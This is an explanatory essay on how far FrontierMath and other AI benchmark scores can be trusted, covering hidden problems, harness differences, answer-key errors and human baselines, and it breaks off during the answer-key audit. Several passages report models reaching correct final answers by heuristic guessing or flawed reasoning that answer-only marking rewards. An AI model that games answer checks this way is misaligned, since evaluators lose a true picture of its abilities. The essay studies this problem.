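# Opaque and legible AI benchmarks: FrontierMath and how much trust a test score deserves

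## What a benchmark score claims, and what outsiders can see of FrontierMath

Researchers use benchmarks to score and compare AI systems. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, called items, with a rule for marking the responses. For each item, the makers store a correct answer or a small program that recognises one, and together these form the answer key. A person or a program compares a system's responses with the key, and the score is the share that match.

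FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, launched it in November 2024 and has published only twelve of the problems. Yang-Hui He, a mathematician who joined the effort to write its hardest problems, calls it the best thermometer of AI's sudden recent improvement in mathematics in his lecture *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). But hardly anyone can read the problems behind the scores, and most people would not understand them if they could.

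### From a score to a claim

GSM8K is a public collection of grade-school word problems that anyone can follow. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* singles out one about a landscaping company that must move 80 flagstones, each weighing 75 pounds, in one trip. The task is to find how many trucks it needs if each can carry 2,000 pounds. A truck can carry only 26 stones, so three trucks carry 78 and a fourth must take the last two. The answer in the key is therefore 4. Dividing the total weight of 6,000 pounds by 2,000 gives the wrong answer, 3. The analyst who wrote the piece got the problem wrong at first, and so did most leading models of mid-2025. In ten tries each, o4-mini-high was never right, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right three times and Grok 4 was right every time.

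Grok 4's ten correct answers out of ten on one question don't by themselves establish that it has a general ability to check its first guess. The analyst therefore tried a geometry puzzle in which the obvious answer is also wrong, and Grok 4 got it right six times out of ten. On another school problem, it correctly stated what a dozen is and then got it wrong on the next line. Together, these results support the weaker claim that the model is sometimes careful. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from a score, so the same score can be more valid for a modest conclusion than for an ambitious one.

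A test has construct validity if it measures the ability its makers say it measures, and it can lack this even when every answer in the key is right. One 2025 problem on the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, was to count the ordered triples of positive integers, none above 729, whose cubes add up to a multiple of 2,187. Solving it by hand takes some background knowledge and a long case-by-case calculation, but a short Python script can also do it. xAI, the developer of Grok 4, had reported AIME scores with a Python tool switched on, and Epoch's analyst advised readers to disregard them because the problems were never meant to stay hard for someone who can write code. A model's harness is the software, tools and limits within which it takes a test, and here the harness changed what the test measured. The problems still looked like a mathematics competition, so the test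 kept its face validity, which is the appearance of measuring the right thing, but that appearance was misleading.

Contamination can also spoil a score. It occurs when test items, or close variants of them, appear in a model's training data, which lets the model answer correctly from memory. Public items are the most exposed, since anyone who gathers text from the internet may pick them up. One precaution is a holdout set, a group of items that the tester keeps from a developer so that someone can check the developer's results independently. A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that leading models score so high that the test no longer separates them. GSM8K was saturated by the time FrontierMath appeared.

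### Four kinds of legibility

Legibility is how far an outsider can tell what a test contains, how the testers ran it and what its score means. It has four parts:

- Access: whether outsiders can see the items.
- Comprehension: whether outsiders who see the items can understand them and judge their difficulty.
- Scale: whether the score comes in terms the reader already knows, or with a comparison to them, such as a medal at a student competition.
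- Procedure: whether the testers disclose the model version, tools, computing budget, number of attempts and marking.

A test can do well on one of these and badly on another. Anyone can download GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but a reader without the right training can't tell a hard question from an easy one. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, is nearly the reverse. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling every enclosed area with yellow. The puzzles that count towards a score are not public, but samples are. In Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back*, written soon after OpenAI announced its model o3 at the end of 2024, the author tried twelve of the samples and solved them all, in most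 cases seeing the rule within five to ten seconds. The hidden puzzles are harder, but the author could still tell what kind of task o3 had done. Its score could also be compared with people's. On its smaller computing budget o3 scored 76%, just below the average for workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

| Test | Access | Comprehension | Scale | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
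| GSM8K (school word problems) | Open | Almost any adult | A percentage, on material every reader has studied | Differs from report to report |
| GPQA (graduate science questions) | Open | Specialists in the right science | A percentage, with experts' scores for comparison | Differs from report to report |
| ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) | Samples open, scored puzzles closed | Almost anyone | A percentage, with ordinary people's scores for comparison | For o3, two computing budgets with a cost per puzzle |
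| FrontierMath | Twelve problems open, the rest closed | A few specialists for each problem | A percentage within tiers of difficulty | Prompt, tools and limits published for Epoch's standard runs |

Publishing sample problems from FrontierMath does little for readers who can't understand them. The Second Thoughts piece is by someone who competed at international level in the Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, and who could make nothing of the problems. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, by an Olympiad silver medallist, says more specifically that most of the samples need so much specialised background that an outsider can't estimate how much reasoning remains for someone who has it. The medallist did notice, in five minutes, that a formula in one sample, on Artin's primitive root conjecture, made no sense as printed. The problem had been public for four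 months, and apparently nobody had reported the error. The problem's author admitted the mistake and corrected it, though he thought "nonsense" too strong a word for the whole problem, since models seemed to have worked out from the context what he meant. An error can go unreported for other reasons, but four months is long enough to suggest that few mathematicians had worked through the statement closely.

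An undisclosed procedure can keep a reader from interpreting a score even when the other three parts are in order. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that its model o3-mini solved 32% of FrontierMath with a Python tool. Epoch ran the model in its own harness and got 11%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful internal harness or more computing power, or that the two had tested different sets of problems, but said it lacked full insight into OpenAI's methods. Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, later attributed the gap to far longer reasoning time than the public product allowed, a difference that publishing every problem would not have revealed.

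### How Epoch builds the test

According to Scientific American, Epoch hired Elliot Glazer, who had recently finished a doctorate in mathematics, for the project in September 2024. The launch announcement, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), followed in November. It describes a collaboration with more than 60 mathematicians, including professors, authors of Olympiad questions and winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. *Can ChatGPT win a Fields Medal?*, from the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, reports that contributors earned up to $1,000 a problem and sent their work over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to keep it out of training data.

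A FrontierMath problem must be new and unpublished, and it must have one definite answer that a program can check: a whole number, a matrix, or a symbolic expression in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Yang-Hui He recalls that the rule was stricter when the hardest problems were written, and that each answer had to be a single exact number of at least about 20 digits. Problems must also be "guessproof", which Besiroglu and colleagues define as a less than 1% chance of hitting the answer without doing the mathematics, so the answers tend to be huge numbers or complicated objects. Random guessing would be right about a quarter of the time on a four-option multiple-choice question, but almost never when the answer is a 25-digit integer.

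Other mathematicians then review each problem to check that the answer is correct and the wording unambiguous, and to assess how hard the problem is. For the launch, Epoch sent a random subsample through a second review and found errors in about 1 problem in 20. That estimate was far too low, and in June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

The difficulty ratings have three components, which Second Thoughts takes from a public explanation by Glazer. Background is the amount of mathematics a solver must already know, from the level of an advanced high-school student up to specialised research. Creativity is the number of hours an expert would need to find the key ideas. Execution is the number of hours the expert would then need to compute the answer. The separation matters because a language model has absorbed far more of the literature than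 any one mathematician, so a problem that is hard mainly for its background may be fairly easy for the model. The two figures in hours are estimates by people who know the problems, and need not be based on timed attempts.

Epoch also sorts the problems into tiers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* defines Tiers 1 to 3 as running from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suitable for an advanced graduate student. Tier 4 is research-level mathematics, added after models had begun to do better than expected on the first three tiers. In May 2025 Epoch flew thirty mathematicians to Berkeley to write Tier 4 problems. Yang-Hui He, one of the thirty, describes the target as a problem that a professional would work on or hand to a collaborator, an advanced postdoctoral researcher or an exceptionally gifted graduate student. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an expert may need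 weeks to solve one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists 350 problems in the original set, 300 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4. The corrected set has 338, split into 295 and 43.

All of this depends on the rule that a program can check the answer. Research mathematicians mostly write proofs, and checking a proof takes an expert's time. Yang-Hui He compares FrontierMath with First Proof, which comes in batches of ten problems because people check the proofs. FrontierMath can hold hundreds of problems, and Epoch can run every new model on them, because marking the answers takes almost no effort. However, only the final answer is checked, not the reasoning behind it. In an article on interviews with four mathematicians, Epoch AI conceded that solving such problems is not quite the same as constructing original proofs.

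### One problem from statement to mark

One of the sample problems Epoch published at launch concerns a polynomial p of degree 19, meaning that its highest power of x is x¹⁹. The pairs of complex numbers (x, y) for which p(x) = p(y) form a curve. This curve always contains the line x = y, because equal inputs give equal outputs, and for most polynomials the rest of it is a single piece. The problem asks for a p whose curve has at least three pieces, not all of them straight lines. It also requires p to have only odd powers of x, real coefficients, a coefficient of 1 on x¹⁹ and a coefficient of −19 on x. The solver then reports one number, p(19).

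Two natural ideas fail. Feeding one polynomial into another would break up the curve, but degrees multiply when you do that, and 19 is prime. The plain power x¹⁹ breaks the curve into nineteen straight lines, which the problem forbids. What does work is a Dickson polynomial. The family starts with D₀ = 2 and D₁ = x, and each later member is x times the previous one minus the one before that:

Dₙ = x·Dₙ₋₁ − Dₙ₋₂

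So D₂ is x² − 2 and D₃ is x³ − 3x. The small case already shows why the family is useful:

(x³ − 3x) − (y³ − 3y) = (x − y)(x² + xy + y² − 3)

The first factor is the line x = y and the second is an ellipse. For D₁₉, the same kind of factoring gives ten pieces, one line and nine quadratic curves.

When it released o3, OpenAI (2025) published a session in which the model solved this problem. The session ran in ChatGPT rather than Epoch's harness, and the prompt included an instruction to use built-in knowledge of the literature. After 55 seconds of reasoning, o3 had settled on D₁₉. It wrote a short Python function that starts from the values 2 and 19 and applies the rule eighteen times, and the function returned 1,876,572,071,974,094,803,391,179. It also wrote code to expand the polynomial, which confirmed the coefficient of −19. OpenAI also published an attempt by the older model o1, which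 proposed x³(x² − 1)⁸ − 19x. This polynomial satisfies all the conditions on powers and coefficients, but o1 claimed incorrectly, and without showing the factors, that its curve breaks up as required. The rest of o1's arithmetic was correct and gave 1,934,999,285,524,070,399,999,639.

Both answers have 25 digits, and they differ by about 3%. Nobody could tell by looking which is right, but a program with the answer key can tell immediately. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the rules of Epoch AI's harness. A model finishes by calling a submission tool with a Python function named "answer". The function takes no input, prints nothing, contains no comments and must return its result within 30 seconds. A correct result earns one point, and a wrong result or a failure to submit earns none. The prompt requires the model to explain its reasoning before submitting, but the explanation earns no points.

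That last rule matters for o3's solution. To be certain of the answer, one has to know that no other polynomial meets the conditions. This is quick to show within the Dickson family. The general member follows the rule Dₙ = x·Dₙ₋₁ − a·Dₙ₋₂, where a is adjustable. In degree 19 the coefficient of x is −19a⁹, and the only real a that makes this −19 is 1. It is much harder to prove that nothing outside the family qualifies, and o3's published response contains no argument for it. The model found a famous family that fitted, confirmed the fit and computed the answer. An examiner marking a written proof might well have deducted points for the gap, but Epoch's marking program would have given full credit.

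"Guessproof", then, rules out blind guesses but not informed ones. After o3's first results, Glazer acknowledged in a statement quoted by Second Thoughts that most of the Tier 3 solutions seen so far, and many in Tier 2, came from heuristic shortcuts and not from real mathematical understanding. A contributor who replied to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* added that the problems vary greatly in how guessable they are, because some writers took the requirement more seriously than others.

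All-or-nothing marking can also hide progress. Naskręcki's *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, a report co-generated with the AI tool Claude Code, describes eleven independent attempts by one model at a single Tier 4 problem. Only one reached the correct answer, although the eleven together contained most of what a solution needs. The model would probably have scored zero if a tester had run it once, but it would have passed if the tester had counted the best of eleven tries. This is only one problem, but it shows why a disclosed procedure has to include the number of attempts.

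Not every sample problem can be summarized in plain language like the one above. Yang-Hui He reproduces a public Tier 4 problem by the number theorist Ken Ono. It starts from an infinite sum and an infinite product, uses four conditions from algebraic number theory to pick out a prime number, takes a limit that depends on that prime, and then does further algebra on the result. The answer is an integer of about seventy digits. In Yang-Hui He's judgement, mathematicians outside analytic and algebraic number theory could not even parse the question.

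### What Epoch shows and what it keeps back

Epoch publishes the full prompt it gives to models. A model may reason at length and run Python as often as it likes, within a budget of 1,000,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Once it has used 660,000 tokens, it must submit an answer in its next message. Each Python call may last 30 seconds and keeps nothing from earlier calls. Epoch lists the mathematical libraries with their version numbers and publishes the code that runs the evaluation. It also has a log viewer where outsiders can follow models' attempts at the public problems step by step, and it recommends these logs as the best way to understand how the evaluation works.

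The test conditions have changed over time. In 2025 the budget was 100,000 tokens, and Epoch AI noted that more and more models were reaching it. Scores from 2025 and late 2026 therefore reflect noticeably different conditions, and corrections to the problems add to the difference. Some runs did not use the standard harness. GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy had no API when Epoch AI first tested them on Tier 4, so its staff used the web apps, with web search available, and marked the answers by hand. When GPT-5 Pro later ran in the standard harness, it again scored 13%, but it did not solve all the same problems.

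Nearly everything that produces the headline score remains hidden. Epoch has not published 326 of the 338 problems in the corrected set, their answers, or the models' attempts at them. The other twelve problems, ten from Tiers 1 to 3 and two from Tier 4, are public but don't count towards the scores on Epoch's site unless Epoch says otherwise. Outsiders can see how a model works on those twelve, but must trust Epoch that the scored problems resemble them. They can't check which scored problems a new model solved, whether it found a shortcut, or whether the answer key was right when the grading program marked an answer wrong.

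OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, sees much more than outsiders do. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, before the corrections OpenAI had the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. Epoch's holdout set was the remaining 53 solutions in Tiers 1 to 3 and the remaining 20 Tier 4 problems with their solutions.

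### The verdict at launch

Few readers can judge the problems, so Epoch showed a selection of the research-level ones to the Fields medallists Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers, and Besiroglu and colleagues published their impressions. Tao called the problems "extremely challenging". He thought that, without a true expert in the area, the only way to solve them in the near term would be for a semi-expert, such as a graduate student in a neighbouring field, to work with algebra software and perhaps a modern AI. Gowers said that they looked like "things I had no idea how to solve" and seemed to be at a different level from Olympiad problems.

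These remarks are good evidence that the problems are too hard for a gifted generalist. They are weaker evidence of how hard the problems are for a specialist because, as Gowers said, none of those he looked at was really in his area. Even leading mathematicians can struggle to understand problems outside their fields. Both men also saw research-level problems, while the full set includes undergraduate material. Tao was not a complete outsider either, since the technical paper's acknowledgements thank him for contributing several problems. A reader copied those acknowledgements into the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2024), a record of discussions among users of the proof-checking language Lean. The day after the launch, another participant in that discussion asked how confident anyone could be that the answers contained no mistakes.

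Epoch tested six leading models for the launch, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It gave them ample time to reason and a Python environment to test their ideas, but none solved more than 2% of the problems. The best models were then scoring above 90% on GSM8K and on MATH, an older set of competition problems. Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills* compared the result with 98% on the mathematics questions in MMLU, another widely used test.

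A score under 2% is easy to interpret without seeing the problems. The models had failed at almost everything, and wrong answers in the key can't explain it, since even the much larger share of faulty problems that Epoch found in 2026 left more than half the set sound. The low score also showed that the test had room to measure improvement, which GSM8K no longer had. Scores then rose quickly, and Yang-Hui He reports that the best public models had reached about 90% on Tier 4 by the summer of 2026. During that rise, outsiders couldn't tell whether a model had earned its score on problems that needed deep ideas or on ones it could answer with a well-informed guess.

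## Turning a percentage into a statement about ability

Even people who knew the hidden problems misread the first high scores. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it reported a score of 25% on FrontierMath. The next day, David Matolcsi, the Olympiad silver medallist who wrote *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, asked Glazer what he thought of it. Glazer was shocked too, and expected a model with that score to "crush the IMO" (the International Mathematical Olympiad) and easily win a gold medal.

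Matolcsi could not try o3 yet, but he could try the smaller o3-mini. OpenAI had reported a provisional score of 32% for o3-mini, which made it look about as good as o3. Matolcsi gave o3-mini problems from school competitions.

Most of the problems Matolcsi used came from KöMaL, a Hungarian contest that sets new problems every month. In the division he used, students have a month to solve six problems out of eight. o3-mini solved about 40% of the five-point problems and very few of the six-point ones. When Matolcsi was in ninth grade, he almost always solved the five-point problems, usually in about an hour. He judged o3-mini to be as good as the best eighth-grader in Hungary. He found that impressive for a language model, but as far as he knew, o3-mini could not solve any recent Olympiad problem.

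### The grasshopper problem

One KöMaL problem from December 2024 is about Jumpy, a grasshopper who jumps around on the positive whole numbers and lands on each exactly once. The solver has to determine whether the jump lengths can also include every positive whole number exactly once.

They can, and the proof gives a method for choosing the jumps. At any stage, let m be the smallest number Jumpy has not visited and d the smallest length Jumpy has not used. Jumpy leaps to a number far beyond all the earlier ones, moves on by d, leaps much further out, and then jumps back to m. The leaps can be as long as necessary, so no length repeats. Starting at 1, the first round visits 3, 4, 7 and 2, with jumps of 2, 1, 3 and 5. The second visits 8, 12, 19 and 5, with jumps of 6, 4, 7 and 14. Each round visits the smallest unvisited number and uses the smallest unused length, so Jumpy eventually visits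 every number and uses every length.

Matolcsi tried repeatedly, but o3-mini never solved this problem and consistently got even the yes-or-no answer wrong. Four Hungarian ninth-graders and one eighth-grader had solved it that December. Olli Järviniemi, the FrontierMath contributor whose sample problem contained the faulty formula, replied that the grasshopper problem is easy and the method standard, and that he had written training material on it himself. Another reader later gave the problem to one of Google's Gemini models. Both before and after it was shown the official solution, the model answered that no such route exists, because its reasoning relied on the false assumption that the visited numbers must fill the line more and more densely.

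### Why the score and the proofs came apart

Matolcsi's main explanation is that FrontierMath problems require an answer, while a problem like the grasshopper's requires a proof. The AIME, the American school competition, also accepts only whole-number answers, and o3-mini did very well on it. Matolcsi finds that the main idea in an AIME problem is almost always obvious to someone who has seen enough of them, and that the difficulty is finishing the calculation correctly in about twelve minutes. He sees no reason in principle why a problem with a numerical answer should need less creativity than a proof, but when he helped choose problems for contests of this kind, creative ones were surprisingly hard to write. He suspects that many FrontierMath problems need fewer ideas than their writers intended.

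A single percentage also hides differences between the problems. Some answers are easier to guess than others, and Järviniemi and another contributor, the University of Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt, both noticed that the problems vary in how much they require depth in one skill or breadth across several. Järviniemi wrote that this mixture makes it hard to get a sense of what 30%, 60% or 85% means.

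Matolcsi's third piece of evidence was that a problem's official difficulty seemed to make little difference to whether the model solved it. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 28% of Tier 3, the hardest tier at the time, against 32% overall. A person who could solve 28% of research-level problems would probably do far better on the easier ones. Matolcsi guessed that a similar share of the problems in each tier happened to need few ideas.

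This is the weakest part of his case. In Epoch's own run of o3-mini at the medium setting, the model did much better on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3. Second Thoughts quotes a breakdown by Glazer from the time of o3's first results, in which about 40% of the solved problems came from Tier 1, 50% from Tier 2 and only 10% from Tier 3, which then made up about a quarter of the benchmark. So the tiers did predict which problems models would solve, though OpenAI's own figures for o3-mini hardly show it.

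The comparison had another flaw, which Matolcsi acknowledged when Glazer pointed it out. The 32% came from a run with far longer reasoning than the public could get, and Matolcsi had used the ordinary chat interface. Glazer's records of the high-scoring run showed extremely long reasoning in which the model raised objections to its own steps, found many of its errors and backtracked until it reached a solution with high confidence. The model that failed on the grasshopper was therefore closer to the one that scored 11% in Epoch's own run, which explains part of the puzzle. Matolcsi had expected extra reasoning time to help very little, so he learned something from this. He still had no idea what to expect of a model that scored 32%.

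### Two hidden tests with the same score

Matolcsi wrote that if the next model scored 60%, this could mean that it had improved from an eighth-grader's level at proofs to a ninth-grader's. But if o3-mini had already solved all the unexpectedly simple problems, the new model would be reasoning like a researcher.

Two imaginary tests show why the score can't settle this. Each has 100 hidden items:

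| Type of item | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine calculations | 30 | 30 |
| Slightly harder calculations | 30 | 10 |
| Research-level problems | 40 | 60 |

If models solve the easier items first, an old model that can do only the routine calculations scores 30% on either test. To reach 60% on Test A, a new model needs to solve only the thirty slightly harder calculations as well. Test B has just ten of those, so the new model must also solve twenty research-level problems. An outsider sees the score rise from 30% to 60% in both cases.

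Publishing the table would let anyone work out that a model with 60% on Test B had solved at least twenty research-level problems, because only forty items are below that level. But this depends on the labels being right. If twenty of the sixty problems labeled research-level can be answered by spotting a pattern, a model could reach 60% without any research ability.

Without the table, readers have to rely on what they already believed. Those who think AI is far from doing research will assume the hidden test is like A, and those who think it is close will assume it is like B, so the score won't help settle their disagreement, even though it was meant to.

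Readers can still use the percentage to compare models, since on either test a model that scores 60% has done more than one that scores 30%. Matolcsi accepted that o3-mini's lead over Claude 3.7 probably reflected a real difference in mathematical ability, and that it is useful to know which companies are ahead. But he thought it would be sad if that were all the AI safety community got out of a benchmark. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) gives some further reason to trust such comparisons: scores on different benchmarks, even in different fields, are so highly correlated that Epoch can combine them into a single index. The index may measure a general ability behind all the scores, or the companies may just be working on many fields at once.

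### A competition for people

Glazer agreed that keeping the problems private made the results less legible to the public. He said Epoch planned to publish mathematicians' comments on the model's reasoning and to hold a competition to show how well people do on the same kind of problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* invited mathematicians to Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 30 March 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* gives the results.

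About forty people took part, in eight teams of four or five. Most teams were split roughly evenly between exceptional undergraduates and specialists who had a graduate degree or were working towards one. Each team had four and a half hours for 23 problems. Teams could search the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside the team. Seven problems were general and within reach of a strong undergraduate, and sixteen were advanced, covering topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. Epoch wanted to compare reasoning rather than knowledge, so it picked problems that needed less background or that suited what the participants knew.

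The average team solved 19% of the problems, and most teams scored between 13% and 26%. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its medium setting, solved five problems, or 22%. Each problem was worth more than four percentage points, so the model beat the average team by less than one problem. Together, the teams solved eight problems (35%), including all five that o4-mini solved.

Epoch AI settled on a human score of 20–30% for these 23 problems. The 19% figure is probably too low for a team with all the necessary knowledge, because no team had specialists in all four advanced subjects. The combined 35% is too high for a fair comparison, because people got up to eight tries at a problem and the model got only one.

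It is harder to estimate how people would do on the whole benchmark, because Tier 3 supplied 70% of the competition problems but only 40% of FrontierMath. Epoch reweighted the results to match FrontierMath's mix, which raised the average team's score to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. Epoch was unsure whether the adjustment was any good. The same method gives o4-mini about 37%, nearly twice its actual score of 19% on the full benchmark, so there is little reason to trust it for people. Epoch's suggested human baseline of 30–50% is a guess. More time might also have raised the human scores. Participants who answered a survey spent an average of 40 minutes on their favourite problem, while o4-mini took 5 to 20 minutes on each.

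Still, the competition gave outsiders a concrete comparison. In the spring of 2025, a leading model did about as well as a good team of students and specialists could do in an afternoon, on problems chosen partly to suit the team. The result didn't show how the model reached its answers, and Epoch asked whether the models were just guessing.

### How the models got their answers

OpenAI gave Epoch 29 of o3-mini's raw reasoning records on FrontierMath problems, and fourteen mathematicians analysed them. *Paperwatch 11.06.2025*, a review of recent AI research (Fedotov, 2025), summarises their findings. The model could generally understand a problem and find the right theorems, and the mathematicians did not think it had memorised the solutions. It readily tested ideas with quick calculations or short pieces of code. However, it also used conjectures without proving them and sometimes got formulas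 wrong. The verdict was that o3-mini is an "erudite vibes-based reasoner that lacks the creativity and formality of professional mathematicians".

This fits what Matolcsi saw much better than any comparison of scores does. A model that can draw on a lot of mathematics and relies on promising patterns can do well when only the final number counts, but badly when someone grades the argument. Fedotov wonders whether training is the cause, since a model rewarded for correct answers may learn to produce them even by guessing at random. That is speculation, because OpenAI had not explained how it trained its models. The study also covers only 29 attempts by one model, and it required OpenAI's cooperation. A later model with the same score may not work the same way.

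Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) uses only Epoch's own grading results to examine how many of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 any model had ever solved. The best score on a single run was 29%. Epoch ran GPT-5 on the whole set 32 times, and the share of problems it had solved at least once rose from 29% after one run to 39% after four, 45% after sixteen and 46% after all 32. Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before, and Epoch estimated that the total would level off below 50%. Epoch then picked ten of the unsolved problems at random and gave GPT-5 another hundred tries at each, all of which failed.

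Adding every other run Epoch had on file, by any model, brought the total to 165 problems, or 57%. Epoch's rough guess was that more runs of the same models would not raise the total above 70%.

Matolcsi asked about a jump from 30% to 60%, which on 290 problems means going from 87 solved to 174. Models had already solved 165 between them, so a model that scored 60% would have to solve at least nine that no model had solved before. The other 78 additional problems could all be ones that earlier models had sometimes solved. Epoch AI treats gains on problems already solved as better reliability, and gains on unsolved ones as a meaningful advance in capability. It can report how many there are of each without revealing any problems.

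Solving a problem for the first time doesn't always take a new idea. ChatGPT Agent solved fourteen problems that no other model had, and Epoch attributed this to its web search tool, because some problems depend on adapting obscure published results. Wrong answer keys can also make a problem look too hard for models when one has already solved it. Epoch allowed for errors in 10% of the problems, but the corrections of 2026 showed that far more had errors.

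### Deep Think on problems anyone can read

Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports the model's FrontierMath score alongside its work on problems that readers can see. Google, which makes Deep Think, commissioned the report, and Epoch kept editorial control. The model scored 29% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 10% on Tier 4, both of which were records in October 2025.

Problem writers had rated each problem in the first three tiers from 1 to 5 for the background knowledge, precision and creativity it required. Epoch compared these ratings with Deep Think's results and found correlations of −0.22 for background, −0.24 for precision and −0.09 for creativity. A correlation of 0 would mean no relation, and −1 would mean that success fell exactly in step with each rise in the rating. Deep Think had somewhat more trouble with problems that needed more knowledge or more careful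 calculation, while the creativity rating made almost no difference. Epoch concluded that Deep Think had improved mainly in knowledge and accurate calculation.

That may well be right, but the evidence is thin. Even the strongest of the three correlations accounts for only about 6% of the variation in results. The creativity ratings are also hard to interpret, since a solver who knows the literature may not have to invent what the problem's writer did. One contributor believed that a formula his problem relied on had never appeared in the literature, but a model found it in slides he had written and forgotten.

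One of the report's more telling examples is a variant of a public sample problem. It is about a procedure for sorting lists, and the solution depends on a formula from a 2020 paper. Deep Think sometimes recalled the formula, though it cited the wrong paper. At other times it tried to derive the formula, but succeeded only by working out small cases and guessing the pattern. Epoch AI says that real FrontierMath problems are designed to resist this strategy, but that models can be quite good at it.

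Epoch also gave Deep Think two problems from the 2024 Olympiad, ten times each. In one of them, Turbo the snail has to cross a board with 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. There is one hidden monster in every row except the first and last, and no column has more than one. When Turbo meets a monster, it goes back to the first row but remembers where the monster was. The task is to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees Turbo gets across.

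The answer is three. On the first attempt, Turbo walks along the second row until it meets the monster there. The rest of that monster's column must be safe, so Turbo only has to get into the column from below the monster, and can go around it on the left or on the right. The third row has only one monster, which can't block both ways round. (If the first monster is at the edge of the board, Turbo needs a different path, shaped like a staircase.)

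Deep Think gave the correct answer, 3, in four of its ten attempts, but its reasoning was completely wrong each time. A program that checks only the final answer would have marked those four attempts correct. Epoch required a proof and counted none of them. On the other Olympiad problem, the model gave the wrong value in nine of ten attempts and didn't prove its answer in the remaining one.

Two professional mathematicians tried the model on problems of their own, and both found it a helpful research assistant. In six of Paata Ivanisvili's eight tests, though, it cited work that didn't exist or didn't contain the claimed result. Dan Romik thought it lacked the originality and deep reasoning of a good mathematician, but could do delicate analysis that would take a professional a lot of effort. A reader learns much more about Deep Think from these comments and the snail than from the 29% figure,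 but Epoch could have reported all of this without running FrontierMath.

### What Olympiad gold proved

In July 2025, seven months after Glazer's prediction, experimental models from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. In a statement reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, OpenAI said its model had worked under the same rules as the contestants, with two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet, and proofs written in ordinary language. Anyone who had taken o3's 25% as a sign that Olympiad gold was near was right, while someone judging by the grasshopper problem alone would probably have expected it to take longer.

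But Glazer's prediction was about o3. According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, a parallel contest tested o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1, all already on the market, and none produced a completely correct solution. This result nearly refutes the prediction, but not strictly, because the public version of o3 was set up differently from the one that scored 25%.

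How OpenAI won its gold also supports Matolcsi. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) reports that a team of three had set out a few months earlier to train a model that could write proofs. OpenAI said this meant going beyond training with clear-cut rewards that a computer can verify. FrontierMath rewards answers that a computer can verify, so a high score on it did not guarantee that a model could write a proof.

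The public version of Deep Think, a variation on Google's gold-medal model, is another example. By Google's own grading, it scored 61% at the 2025 Olympiad, enough for a bronze medal. It scored 29% on FrontierMath, between the 25% reported for o3 and the 32% reported for o3-mini. The testing conditions were not the same, but models with similar FrontierMath scores evidently differed greatly in how well they wrote proofs.

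The Olympiad result was also flawed evidence. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the 2025 exam had only one hard problem instead of the usual two, and the gold-medal models failed to solve it. Even with a public test, it was hard to predict what would come next. Litt warned that month against reading too much into the gold medals, since contestants spend an hour and a half on each problem and good research takes months or years. He listed obstacles to research by AI, such as long-term planning and a lack of training data, but allowed that some or all of them might be solved soon or might already have been.

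## Finding wrong answers in the test itself

When a model's answer differs from the answer key, the marking program gives no credit, even if the key is wrong. A reader can check the key to the flagstone problem by redoing the sum, but almost nobody outside Epoch and OpenAI can check the FrontierMath key. For nineteen months after the launch, far more of its problems were faulty than Epoch believed.

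### The FrontierMath audit

Second reviews at launch found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Besiroglu and colleagues called this rate comparable to those of other major benchmarks such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They promised more expert review and larger bounties for finding mistakes.

In January 2026, Epoch AI found errors in two Tier 4 problems. One had a faulty grader, so Epoch regraded its saved answers and credited GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and three settings of GPT-5.2. The other had an error in the question itself, which made the old answers useless, so Epoch gave the corrected question to every model that had scored above 10% on the tier. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 solved it.

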